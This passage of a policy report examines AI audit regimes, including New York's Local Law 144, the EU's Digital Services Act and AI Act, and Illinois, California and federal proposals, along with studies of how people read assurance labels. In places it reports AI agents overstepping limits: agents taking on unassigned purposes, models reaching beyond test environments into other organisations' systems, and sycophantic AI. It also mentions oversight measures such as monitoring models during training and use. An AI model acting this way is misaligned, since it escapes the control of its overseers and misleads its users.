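All these arrangements assume that someone can list the suppliers before the product goes into use, but an AI agent can add suppliers while it works by searching the web, calling other companies' services or recruiting other agents. If the app maker let an agent look up doses, the agent might use a drug database one day and a website unknown to the company the next.

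Schnurr says a provider would find it particularly difficult to get a written agreement from such a website, whose owner may not know that a high-risk system is using it. The AI Act exempts suppliers of free, open-source components other than general-purpose models from this requirement, but most websites, though free to visit, are not open source. Whether their owners should also be exempt is an open question.

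The rules on purpose also fit agents badly. A company becomes a provider when it gives a general system a high-risk purpose, but an agent with access to personnel files might start comparing job candidates without anyone deciding that it should. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines cover linked agents whose combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. This would stop companies from avoiding the rules by splitting a task between agents, but it doesn't settle who is responsible when nobody chose the purpose.

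A bill of materials can record the outside services that an agent normally uses, but not those it finds later. The G7 agencies considered a field for how much a system decides on its own but left it out, partly because countries may deal with autonomy through other rules.

The app maker could restrict the agent to an approved list of services, record every call, and test what happens when a service returns a wrong answer or none. The UK code already requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions it needs. A fixed list will make the agent less useful for some tasks, but not for looking up a dose, because a hospital would want the answer to come from a drug database it trusts. An app maker that lets its agent choose services freely should be responsible for what they return, because no other firm in the chain decided to rely on them.

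## Whether laws that require audits work

A hospital can refuse to buy a transcription app if the maker won't share its evidence. Job applicants don't have that choice, because the employer picks the software that scores their applications, and they may never learn it exists. If the employer sees no benefit in an audit, there is unlikely to be one unless a law requires it.

### The case for leaving audits voluntary

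Laws that require audits take years to put in place, whereas a company can start a voluntary audit as soon as it finds an auditor. New York City passed Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring tools, in 2021 but did not begin enforcing it until July 2023. ChatGPT was released between those dates, seven months before enforcement began.

A law can also lock in poor methods. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. The California Chamber of Commerce made a similar argument against a bill to create a state register of AI auditors. According to Citizen Portal's summary of the hearing, the chamber's representative called the bill "premature" because no objective standards existed for judging auditors, and said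 that a register without them would "breed distrust".

The other objection is cost. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even a limited audit of a frontier developer can cost $600,000, which is 0.12% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. If a law required an audit at that price from an app maker with annual revenue of $2 million, the company would spend 30% of its revenue on it.

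### The case for compulsion

Economists have a reason to think that voluntary audits might be enough. Suppose four app makers know that their products produce 1, 2, 5 and 20 wrong doses per 10,000 drafts. The best one publishes an audit. Buyers now expect the other three to average 9, so the maker with a rate of 2 gains by publishing too. The remaining two would average 12.5, so the maker with a rate of 5 also publishes. Only the worst doesn't publish, and buyers can infer from this that it is the worst. Economists call this unravelling.

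Unravelling works only if buyers notice when a vendor discloses nothing and care about it. An employer may lose little when its hiring tool wrongly rejects women, so a vendor with a poor impact ratio can stay silent without losing customers. High costs also weaken unravelling, because a good small firm may stay silent to save money. Supporters of mandatory audits conclude that the companies with the most to hide won't disclose voluntarily, and that the people at risk often can't make them.

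### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's law is the longest-running mandate for AI bias audits. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people in the city must have an independent auditor check the tool within the year before it is used. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by both together. The employer must publish a summary of the results, and must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

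The employer decides whether its tool is covered. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose a tool scores CVs. An employer that interviews the 50 highest scorers has to comply, and so does one that gives the score a weight of 40% and splits the rest equally between experience and a recruiter's opinion. But an employer that gives the score 33%, experience 34% and the recruiter's opinion 33% is exempt, although the score matters almost as much. Many recruiters use no fixed weights. They look at the score, read the CV and decide, and nobody outside the company can tell how much the score counted.

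### Employers that stayed silent

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because an employer without a covered tool has nothing to publish. The 18 reports would represent 90% of covered employers if 20 of the 391 used covered tools, but only 9% if 200 did. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

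Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, the traditional American threshold. Most of the tools may pass men and women, and people of different races, at similar rates. But employers with bad results also had good reason to drop the tool or decide that the law didn't apply to them, because a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue. The city let employers judge whether the law covered them, which made the audit close to optional, and voluntary disclosure would produce much the same pattern of results.

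Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Auditing Work* after interviewing 16 auditors and other experts who worked with the law. They found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and there was wide disagreement about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The Center for Democracy & Technology also says the law appears to have been "scoped too narrowly to meaningfully change employer behavior".

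### An enforcer that waited for complaints

A narrow law can still work on the employers it covers if someone checks that they comply. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, published in December 2025, reports that New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and received two between July 2023 and June 2025. Applicants can hardly complain about a tool they haven't been told about. Those who do suspect that one was used may not reach the department. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, operators failed to direct three-quarters of them to the right department.

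The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. So some of the non-disclosure that Wright and colleagues recorded was probably unlawful.

Higher fines would not have helped much. An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could already owe about $546,000 in fines, which would worry most small businesses if they expected the city to catch them.

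### An audit with no pass mark

Full compliance would still have given applicants limited protection. Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it might face a discrimination claim. Auditors don't have to check for bias by age or disability. Groves and colleagues argue that the law relied on publicity to change employers' behaviour, which has little effect when applicants need the job or never see the report.

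The city also lets several employers that use the same tool pool their data for one audit. This makes audits cheaper, but it can hide a problem at one of the employers.

| Employer | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large employer | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 1.00 |
| Small employer | 100 of 200 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Both together | 500 of 1,200 (41.7%) | 460 of 1,200 (38.3%) | 0.92 |

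The small employer could lawfully publish the ratio of 0.92 because it contributed data to the audit. Requiring auditors to also report each employer's own ratio would fix this. But better methods alone would have improved the reports of only 18 of the 391 employers. To reach the others, the city would need to cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, and then inspect employers without waiting for complaints.

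New York's experience gives some support to both sides. Opponents of mandatory audits were right that unclear definitions and unsettled auditing standards would cause trouble. But the law is a poor test of whether mandatory audits work, because most employers could decide that it didn't apply to them.

### Yearly audits of Europe's largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act is a better test, because the companies don't decide whether it covers them. The European Commission names the online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and each must pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors check whether the companies meet duties such as handling reports of illegal content, explaining how recommender systems choose what people see, and assessing risks to children and elections.

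Most of the first reports appeared in late 2024. EY audited Google's services and Meta's Facebook and Instagram, KPMG audited TikTok, FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, a British startup, audited Wikipedia. The auditors typically found that a platform met most of its duties but not all. Under the Commission's rules, one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that fails one duty out of 50 gets the same overall opinion as one that fails 30, so readers have to look at the individual findings. The platform must respond to the auditor's recommendations within a month and give reasons for any it doesn't follow.

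Critics doubt how much these audits reveal. In *Taming the Few* (2021), written before the law took effect, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt warned that auditors who depended on very large platforms for their fees might come to serve the platforms' interests. The law requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they identify, but it doesn't say how to measure effectiveness, and auditors often used definitions and benchmarks that the platforms had supplied. An auditor could confirm that a platform assessed the risks to children every year without learning whether a change to its feed had made children safer. Some auditors also gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which were often the ones readers most wanted to know about.

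Even so, the law produced the audits, which Local Law 144 mostly failed to do. The Commission, which enforces it, also investigates on its own initiative and can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its misleading blue tick, its register of advertisements and its refusal to give researchers proper access to data. Legal requirements seem able to get audits done when a public body decides who needs one. Useful audits also require clear criteria and auditors who don't fear losing the client. In Gujarat, where pollution audits were compulsory, auditors whom the plants chose and paid still filed false readings.

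### Conformity assessment under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act instead requires a check, called a conformity assessment, before a high-risk system is sold. The provider must show that the system meets requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. Providers often do this assessment themselves, without an outside assessor.

| High-risk system | Who carries out the assessment |
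|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for hiring, education, credit, public benefits and similar uses | The provider itself |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider if it fully applies harmonised standards, and otherwise an outside body |
| Products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices | Usually an outside body, under the procedure in the product's own law |

The outside body is called a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved as competent and independent. When it assesses a biometric system, it reads the technical documents and can examine the data used for training and testing. If it still can't reach a conclusion, it can ask for access to the model.

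Harmonised standards turn the Act's general requirements into detailed ones. For example, the Act requires systems to be appropriately accurate, and a standard can specify how to measure and record accuracy. European standards bodies write the standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. Finishing the standards will reduce the number of outside checks on biometric systems, because providers who apply the standards in full can assess their own systems.

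The standards bodies missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025, which was a main reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 or, for regulated products, August 2028. Until then, no provider has to complete an assessment under the AI Act, although medical devices already need one under medical device law. The postponement supports the argument that mandatory audits have to wait for standards, but it also gives companies that dislike the rules a reason to let work on the standards slow.

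Neither New York's system nor Europe's gives job applicants an independent assessment of an entire CV-scoring tool. In New York, an outside auditor calculates a few ratios. In Europe, the vendor will have to examine far more of the tool, but will do the assessment itself. Authorities can inspect the tool afterwards and fine the vendor up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small firms.

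### Illinois: compulsory audits from 2028

American states' audit requirements expanded from hiring tools to frontier AI developers in 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Illinois governor signed the state's law on 6 July. California and New York already required large developers to be open about their safety practices, but Illinois was the first state to require an independent audit every year. The bill passed the state Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

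The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit rule to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and whose revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. From January 2028, they must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. They must also hire a third party each year to audit their compliance.

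The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence" and experience with specialists in frontier safety. But nobody licenses auditors, and the Act requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist yet for this work. Auditors are entitled to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require them to read these on its premises and restrict note-taking.

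Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also receives the redacted copy, but the Act gives it no clear right to demand the full report. A developer that skips its audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can sue. Since a thorough audit could cost $1 million or more, skipping the first one might cost a developer no more than doing it.

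Thresholds for computing and revenue leave less room for argument than New York's rules on how much a score counts, but they will become outdated. As training becomes more efficient, a developer could build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations and not be covered by the law.

The larger weakness is that each developer sets its own risk thresholds, and the auditor doesn't have to judge whether they are strict enough. Suppose a developer's framework forbids the release of any model that helps novices complete more than 20% of a set of weapons-related tasks. The auditor would have to report the release of a model that scored 25%, but wouldn't have to say whether 20% was already too high.

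### California and Virginia: rules for the auditors

California has instead chosen to regulate auditors. It signed two laws on 9 September 2026. One, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write criteria for independent verification organisations (IVOs), auditors whom the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. The criteria must take account of IVOs' technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the company they assess. IVOs may accept market-rate fees from that company, and must report each year on their methods and on relevant changes in their funding.

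No company has to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an auditor's check of the system under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, which gives companies a modest reason to volunteer. A California State Assembly analysis describes an earlier version of the law that would have created a commission to write both minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for safety. The final law includes neither the commission nor the two levels of standards.

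The companion law sets up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" audit without registering, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Under SB 813, a covered audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants can avoid some requirements because they already answer to their own board.

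Lawmakers softened AB 1405's rules on auditor independence. An earlier version would have made auditors wait 12 months before taking a job with a company they had audited. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job with a company only while they are auditing it.

Virginia has so far only ordered a study. HB 797 directs a state commission to recommend how to license independent verification organizations (IVOs), and legislators could consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised on the Illinois and California bills.

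The Illinois and California laws would work better together. Illinois will require audits but will not check whether the auditors are qualified. If Illinois developers chose auditors who met California's criteria for registration, that would partly fill this gap. It would also create some demand for those auditors, whom California will not require anyone to hire.

### The federal draft

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would combine both parts. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, and large frontier developers would have to hire one within a year and then every six months. The bill is a discussion draft dated 2 June 2026, by U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and has no legal force.

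Under the draft, an IVO would judge whether a developer's safeguards were good enough as well as whether the developer followed its own rules. It could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would have to disclose any material limits on what it could see. If new information overturned an earlier finding, the IVO would have seven days to tell the government. The center could revoke the licence of an IVO that approved models with inadequate safeguards.

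However, the draft sets an odd standard for safeguards, calling them acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose an auditor expects a model to bring $20 billion of benefits and to have a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is $1 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes, even if a cheap safeguard could halve the risk. British safety law would normally require that safeguard. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate such probabilities, so two competent IVOs could also reach opposite verdicts.

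The draft would also shield licensed IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This might persuade firms worried about liability to take on the work, but a careless IVO would have little to fear except losing its licence. Audit reports would go to the government and be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the center would publish only summaries of findings across companies. A developer could be penalized up to $1 million for each day of a violation, so going a year without hiring an IVO could cost it up to $365 million, compared with $1 million for a first missed audit in Illinois.

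The audit requirement would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it, which leaves time for four or five rounds of audits. During those three years, the draft would also block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. That could override at least part of the Illinois Act, though states could still regulate what happens once a model is in use.

### The White House accord

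On 29 September 2026, while Congress considered its options, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed an accord with President Trump. The accord creates no legal requirements. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

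The accord had no deadlines, but the White House published some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. There is no deadline for auditors to finish an audit.

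The order of these steps is awkward because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to check. Companies will also write those standards themselves.

The accord supports the claim that voluntary schemes are faster. If the companies keep their promise, they will have auditors about three months after signing, whereas Illinois allowed about 18 months between the governor's signature and the start of its audit rule. The accord is also some evidence against the idea that companies with something to hide never volunteer. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models went beyond test environments or entered other organisations' systems. But these companies were under intense public and political pressure, which a less famous developer might not feel. Amazon and Microsoft, which also build large models, are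 not among the six signatories.

### How the measures compare

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who may audit | Auditor's access | What the public sees | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | In force | Anyone independent of the tool and the employer | No right to data | Summary of impact ratios | $1,500 per violation, counted daily |
| EU Digital Services Act | In force | Independent firms with proven expertise | All relevant data and premises | Report, with redactions | 6% of worldwide turnover |
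| EU AI Act, where an outside body is needed | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Bodies that national authorities approve | Documents, data and, if necessary, the model | No assessment report | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, with audits from January 2028 | Competent third parties, without a licence | All materials reasonably needed | Summary and redacted report | $1 million, then $3 million |
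| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed, with criteria due by January 2028 and a register by January 2029 | Registered auditors, some with IVO status | Left to the auditor and client | Auditors' details, not their findings | Removal from the register and referral |
| Virginia HB 797 | Study only | Not yet decided | Not yet decided | Not yet decided | Not yet decided |
| Federal draft | Proposal | Licensed IVOs | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Summaries across companies | $1 million per violation per day |
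| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | An "independent" auditor, not defined | Not specified | Not specified | None |

None of the American measures aimed at frontier developers has yet produced a compulsory audit, so the evidence on whether such audits work comes from hiring tools, online platforms and older fields such as pollution control. The Illinois Act and the federal draft differ mainly in who can read the results. The Illinois Act gives the public a redacted report on each developer but doesn't guarantee that officials can see the rest. Under the federal draft, officials could read everything, but a hospital choosing between two base models would learn nothing about either from the audits. A law could easily require both a full report for the regulator and a redacted one for everyone else.

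Illinois has at least avoided New York's most damaging mistake. From January 2027, a year before the audits begin, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the state, which will publish a list of those that have filed. A developer that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day, which is trivial for such a company, but anyone will be able to compare the list with the companies known to train the largest models and ask why any are missing.

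## How findings are reported and what readers take from them

From 2028, large frontier developers in Illinois will have to publish redacted audit reports. These will help only if readers interpret them correctly, and even a short, accurate sentence can mislead. If an assessor writes only "no errors found" after testing the hospital app on 3,000 recordings, a ward manager may conclude that the app never gets a dose wrong. The result supports only the weaker claim in the app maker's safety case, that no more than one draft in 1,000 contains a wrong dose.

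### What a sound report contains

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to have a standard structure that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The table applies a more detailed version to the hospital app.

| Item | Example | What a reader might wrongly assume without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | No more than one draft in 1,000 contains a wrong dose | The assessor checked everything in the summaries |
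| Criteria | A dose is wrong if the drug, number or unit differs from the doctor's final instruction | Every assessor counts errors in the same way |
| System version | Version 4.2, with the base model from March | The result applies to whatever version is now in use |
| Evidence | No errors in 3,000 independent recordings | The assessor also watched doctors use the app |
| Exclusions | Children's clinics and visits with an interpreter | The result covers every patient |
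| Level of assurance | Reasonable | A quick review was a thorough one, or the reverse |
| Conclusion | The evidence supports the claim | The assessor recommends the app |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027, or the next change of base model if that comes sooner | The finding lasts indefinitely |

AI systems change so often that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, but report writers may overlook the expiry date. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to be published with the conditions under which it holds, and to expire automatically when an important condition is no longer met. The app maker could do this with a web page that marks the report as expired when the base model changes, whereas a PDF on the hospital's shared drive would still look valid.

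Readers also need to know who did what. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), a public report on a hiring tool under New York City's law, opens with a letter that separates the company's responsibilities from the auditor's. It also has sections on independence and on matters outside the audit's scope.

### The accountants' four conclusions

Accountants working under ISAE 3000 choose among four conclusions, depending on whether the claim is wrong or the evidence is missing, and on how widespread the problem is.

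| Conclusion | When the assessor gives it | Example for the hospital app |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | The evidence supports the claim | "In our opinion, version 4.2 puts a wrong dose in no more than one draft in 1,000." |
| Qualified | The claim holds apart from a limited but important error or gap in the evidence | "Except in the cardiology clinic, where we had too few recordings to judge, version 4.2 puts a wrong dose in no more than one draft in 1,000." |
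| Adverse | The claim is wrong in a way that makes it misleading as a whole | "The claim is incorrect, because about one draft in 200 contained a wrong dose across the clinics we tested." |
| Disclaimer | So much evidence is missing that the assessor can't judge | "We give no conclusion, because the app maker did not let us test the app on our own recordings." |

An unmodified conclusion means only that the claim is true, not that the product is good. If the app maker claimed that no more than one draft in ten contained a wrong dose, it could get an unmodified conclusion even though the product was dangerous. A hospital should be wary of a company that caused a disclaimer by withholding evidence, even though a disclaimer can sound neutral.

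A company can also avoid a qualified conclusion by narrowing the scope in advance. If the app maker and the assessor agree to leave out the cardiology clinic, the missing recordings no longer affect the conclusion, which becomes unmodified. Readers will notice the omission only if they check the exclusions.

The four grades that Kim and colleagues propose use terms from financial auditing, but three of them compare the system with good practice instead of with the company's claim. An app maker could therefore describe a poor system truthfully and still get a low grade. The fourth and lowest grade works like an auditor's disclaimer.

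### What each format loses

| Format | Main readers | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | The company's board and, in some cases, regulators | Most of the public, who can't see it and might not follow it |
| Redacted summary | Buyers, researchers and journalists | Confidential evidence, so readers can't tell whether a cut hides a bad result |
| Certificate or mark | Patients and busy buyers | The exclusions, the size of the margin and often the claim itself |
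| Score | People comparing several products | The reasons for the score and the pattern of strengths and weaknesses |

Suppose a mark requires no more than one wrong dose in 1,000 drafts. An app that only just passes gets the same mark as one that makes a single error in a million drafts. A score would distinguish the two, but a score averaged across several areas might hide a weakness in one of them. An app that scores 90 out of 100 on each of doses, privacy and accents has the same average as one that scores 100, 100 and 70, but a patient with a strong regional accent would be better off with the first.

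People who favour simple marks argue that hardly anyone reads a detailed report. Those who favour detail reply that people who rely on a mark have to trust something they can't check. Participants in an interview study of AI labels, *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), differed in a similar way. One wanted a central body, so that not everyone could "make up their own label". Others valued being able to check the certification framework for themselves, though there was also concern that technical measures might overwhelm or bore ordinary users.

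### What the public makes of assurance

The UK government commissioned research on how to explain assurance to the public. For *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024), Thinks Insight & Strategy held two rounds of online focus groups, a week apart, with the same 35 people. Participants discussed AI in general, then reacted to assurance terms applied to self-driving cars, personalised healthcare, lesson planning and face recognition on phones.

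| Term | What participants made of it | How much it reassured them |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Clear, like the testing of seat belts and airbags | High |
| Risk assessment | Clear, and familiar to many from work | High |
| Validation | Clear, and suggested an independent check | High |
| Performance testing | Clear, but something companies do to improve their products | Medium |
| Impact assessment | Seemed clear, but they took it to mean checking how well a system works | Medium |
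| Audit | Mostly clear, though they were unsure how it applied to AI | Medium |
| Bias audit, compliance audit, conformity assessment | Jargon | Low |
| Formal verification | Jargon | Low |

This ranking has little to do with how strong the evidence is. Formal verification can provide a mathematical proof, yet it reassured people less than "validation", which could describe almost any check. Participants liked "validation" partly because its explanation mentioned independence.

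Participants cared at least as much about who did the checking as about how it was done. They thought developers were too interested in profit to judge their own products, and wanted an assessor with expertise and no stake in the result. For healthcare, they preferred well-known bodies such as the NHS. They liked "certified company" least of three kinds of certification, because they assumed the company would do its own checks. The term "trusted third party" didn't help much either, because they couldn't tell whether it meant an independent body or another business.

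Readers who can't evaluate a technical method can sensibly judge an assessment by who did it and who paid for it. A patient, for example, can't assess a method for counting wrong doses but can ask who paid for the count. A public summary should therefore name the assessor and the payer near the top.

Most participants felt it was enough to know that a product was certified, and few wanted the details. But some wouldn't trust a self-driving car even with a certificate, and nobody needed one to unlock a phone with their face. The study had only 35 participants, so it is better at revealing misunderstandings than at showing how common they are. It also recorded what people said in a discussion rather than what they did, and the researchers note that participants already used products such as Alexa without asking for such information.

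### Whether trust follows quality

Experiments can show more directly whether labels change people's choices. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults to imagine visiting a clinic where an AI system would diagnose a rash. Each person saw six pairs of visits with randomly varied features and chose one visit from each pair.

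| Information about the visit | Change in the chance of choosing it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist, compared with worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner, compared with worse | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | +18.4 |
| Training data representative of the US population, compared with no information | +11.9 |
| Approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | +11.1 |
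| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital group | +11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | +7.8 |
| Training data disproportionately white, male and wealthy, compared with no information | No significant change |

People's ratings of how much they would trust the diagnosis followed much the same pattern. Performance mattered most, but FDA approval and Mayo certification together would be worth 22.2 points if their effects add up, which the study didn't test. That is slightly more than the gain from performing as well as a general practitioner rather than worse. People also reacted to skewed training data as if they had been told nothing, although such data can make a system less accurate for some patients.

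*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 340 American patients compared labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Regulatory approval on the label made patients 19.3 percentage points more likely to trust a device, and high rather than low accuracy made them 16.6 points more likely. Outside validation, compared with the developer's own, added only 2.8 points. Experts would give it much more weight, since Epic's first sepsis model did markedly worse when outsiders tested it at other hospitals.

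Over 80% of the ratings in that study described the labels as easy to understand, but people can find a label easy and still misread it. In *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, one participant said she probably wouldn't trust a technology that was less than 75% accurate. Others asked a better question, which was what false alarms and missed cases would mean for them. If 2% of the people who wear a watch have an irregular heartbeat, a watch that never raises an alarm misses all of them but is still 98% accurate.

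Experience with an AI system may affect people's trust in it more than a certificate or proof does. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an online bank. One group had a certified human adviser, and the other three had an automated one. Of those three, one read that a reliable agency had certified the automated adviser, one read that a mathematical proof showed it would respect their preferences, and one read neither. Neither kind of assurance had much effect on trust. The median investment was higher with the proof, at €65,000 against €50,000, but the study found no reliable effect on the amount. Learning that an investment had succeeded or failed changed trust substantially.

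A single outcome is a poor guide to quality. If one app puts a wrong dose in 1 in 100 drafts and another in 1 in 1,000, then after one visit 99% of patients with the worse app will have seen no error, compared with 99.9% with the better one. Patients can't learn the difference from their own visits, so somebody else has to measure it.

People's stated trust in an AI system may also differ from their behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people used an AI system that was too ready to agree with them. Warnings about the flattery or its effects lowered several ratings of the system, including trust, by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, but had limited effect on how far its advice swayed people. A survey that measured only trust would have overstated how useful the warnings were.

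Together, the experiments support using a short label that gives a measured result. The hospital could tell patients that the app gets fewer than one dose in 1,000 wrong, that a named laboratory checked this, and that the finding expires in June 2027. Patients respond to a claimed performance figure whether or not it is true, so someone at the hospital should check the label against the full report.

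### HireVue's audit

HireVue sells software that scores job candidates from recorded interviews and games. According to Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American non-profit, complained to the Federal Trade Commission in 2019 that HireVue's use of AI was unfair and deceptive. The company said it had done nothing illegal. It then hired ORCAA, a consultancy led by the author Cathy O'Neil, to audit ready-made assessments for early-career candidates, one use of its software.

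ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) reports that the audited HireVue assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also clearly states the limits of the work, which was "not a comprehensive audit" of HireVue's algorithms and left out assessments the company built for particular clients. HireVue had not yet studied regional accents among English speakers, and considered disability and religion only where it had the data. ORCAA accepted the company's word on which problems it had fixed.

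In January 2021, HireVue (2021) announced the results of ORCAA's audit in a press release, saying in the headline that it "leads the industry" in transparent and ethical AI. HireVue quoted the favourable finding and called the audited assessment "a representative use case", although ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". The release mentioned none of the audit's other limits, so an employer who read only the release could easily have taken a review of one product as an endorsement of all HireVue's products.

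HireVue has a reasonable defence. It said in the release that the audit covered early-career hiring, and it told readers where to find the full report. It may have used "representative" to mean only that it had built the assessment in its usual way. ORCAA had encouraged it to choose a challenging case, so a good result might be some evidence about easier ones. No law required the audit, and ORCAA gave the company credit for commissioning it. HireVue later paid for more evaluations, including a review of its methods by Landers Workforce Science in April 2021 and bias audits across several job levels that began in 2023.

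Even so, the press release left out information that readers needed. The audit had prompted an analysis of the roughly 5% of videos that the software set aside for a person to score, and this share differed between ethnic groups. HireVue traced much of the difference to very short answers and said it had closed the gap by letting the software score them. Employers would have learned more from these details than from the sentence in the press release. Auditors could reduce the problem by writing a short public summary themselves and requiring clients who quote a finding to include its scope.

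### What developers disclose

Readers can check a claim only if developers publish enough about it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of their training data to their protection for whistleblowers. It is the latest edition of an index that began in 2023.

| Group | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
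|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored higher than those that sell to consumers, perhaps because business customers ask for more documents.

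Most companies publish test results for their main models, but often with too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A buyer therefore can't tell how much of a high score comes from the model's ability and how much from training on the test questions.

The addition of new companies can't explain all of the fall in scores since 2024. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that Meta's own score dropped from 60 to 31, though the new indicators might account for that drop. Some of the decline certainly reflects reduced disclosure. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not.

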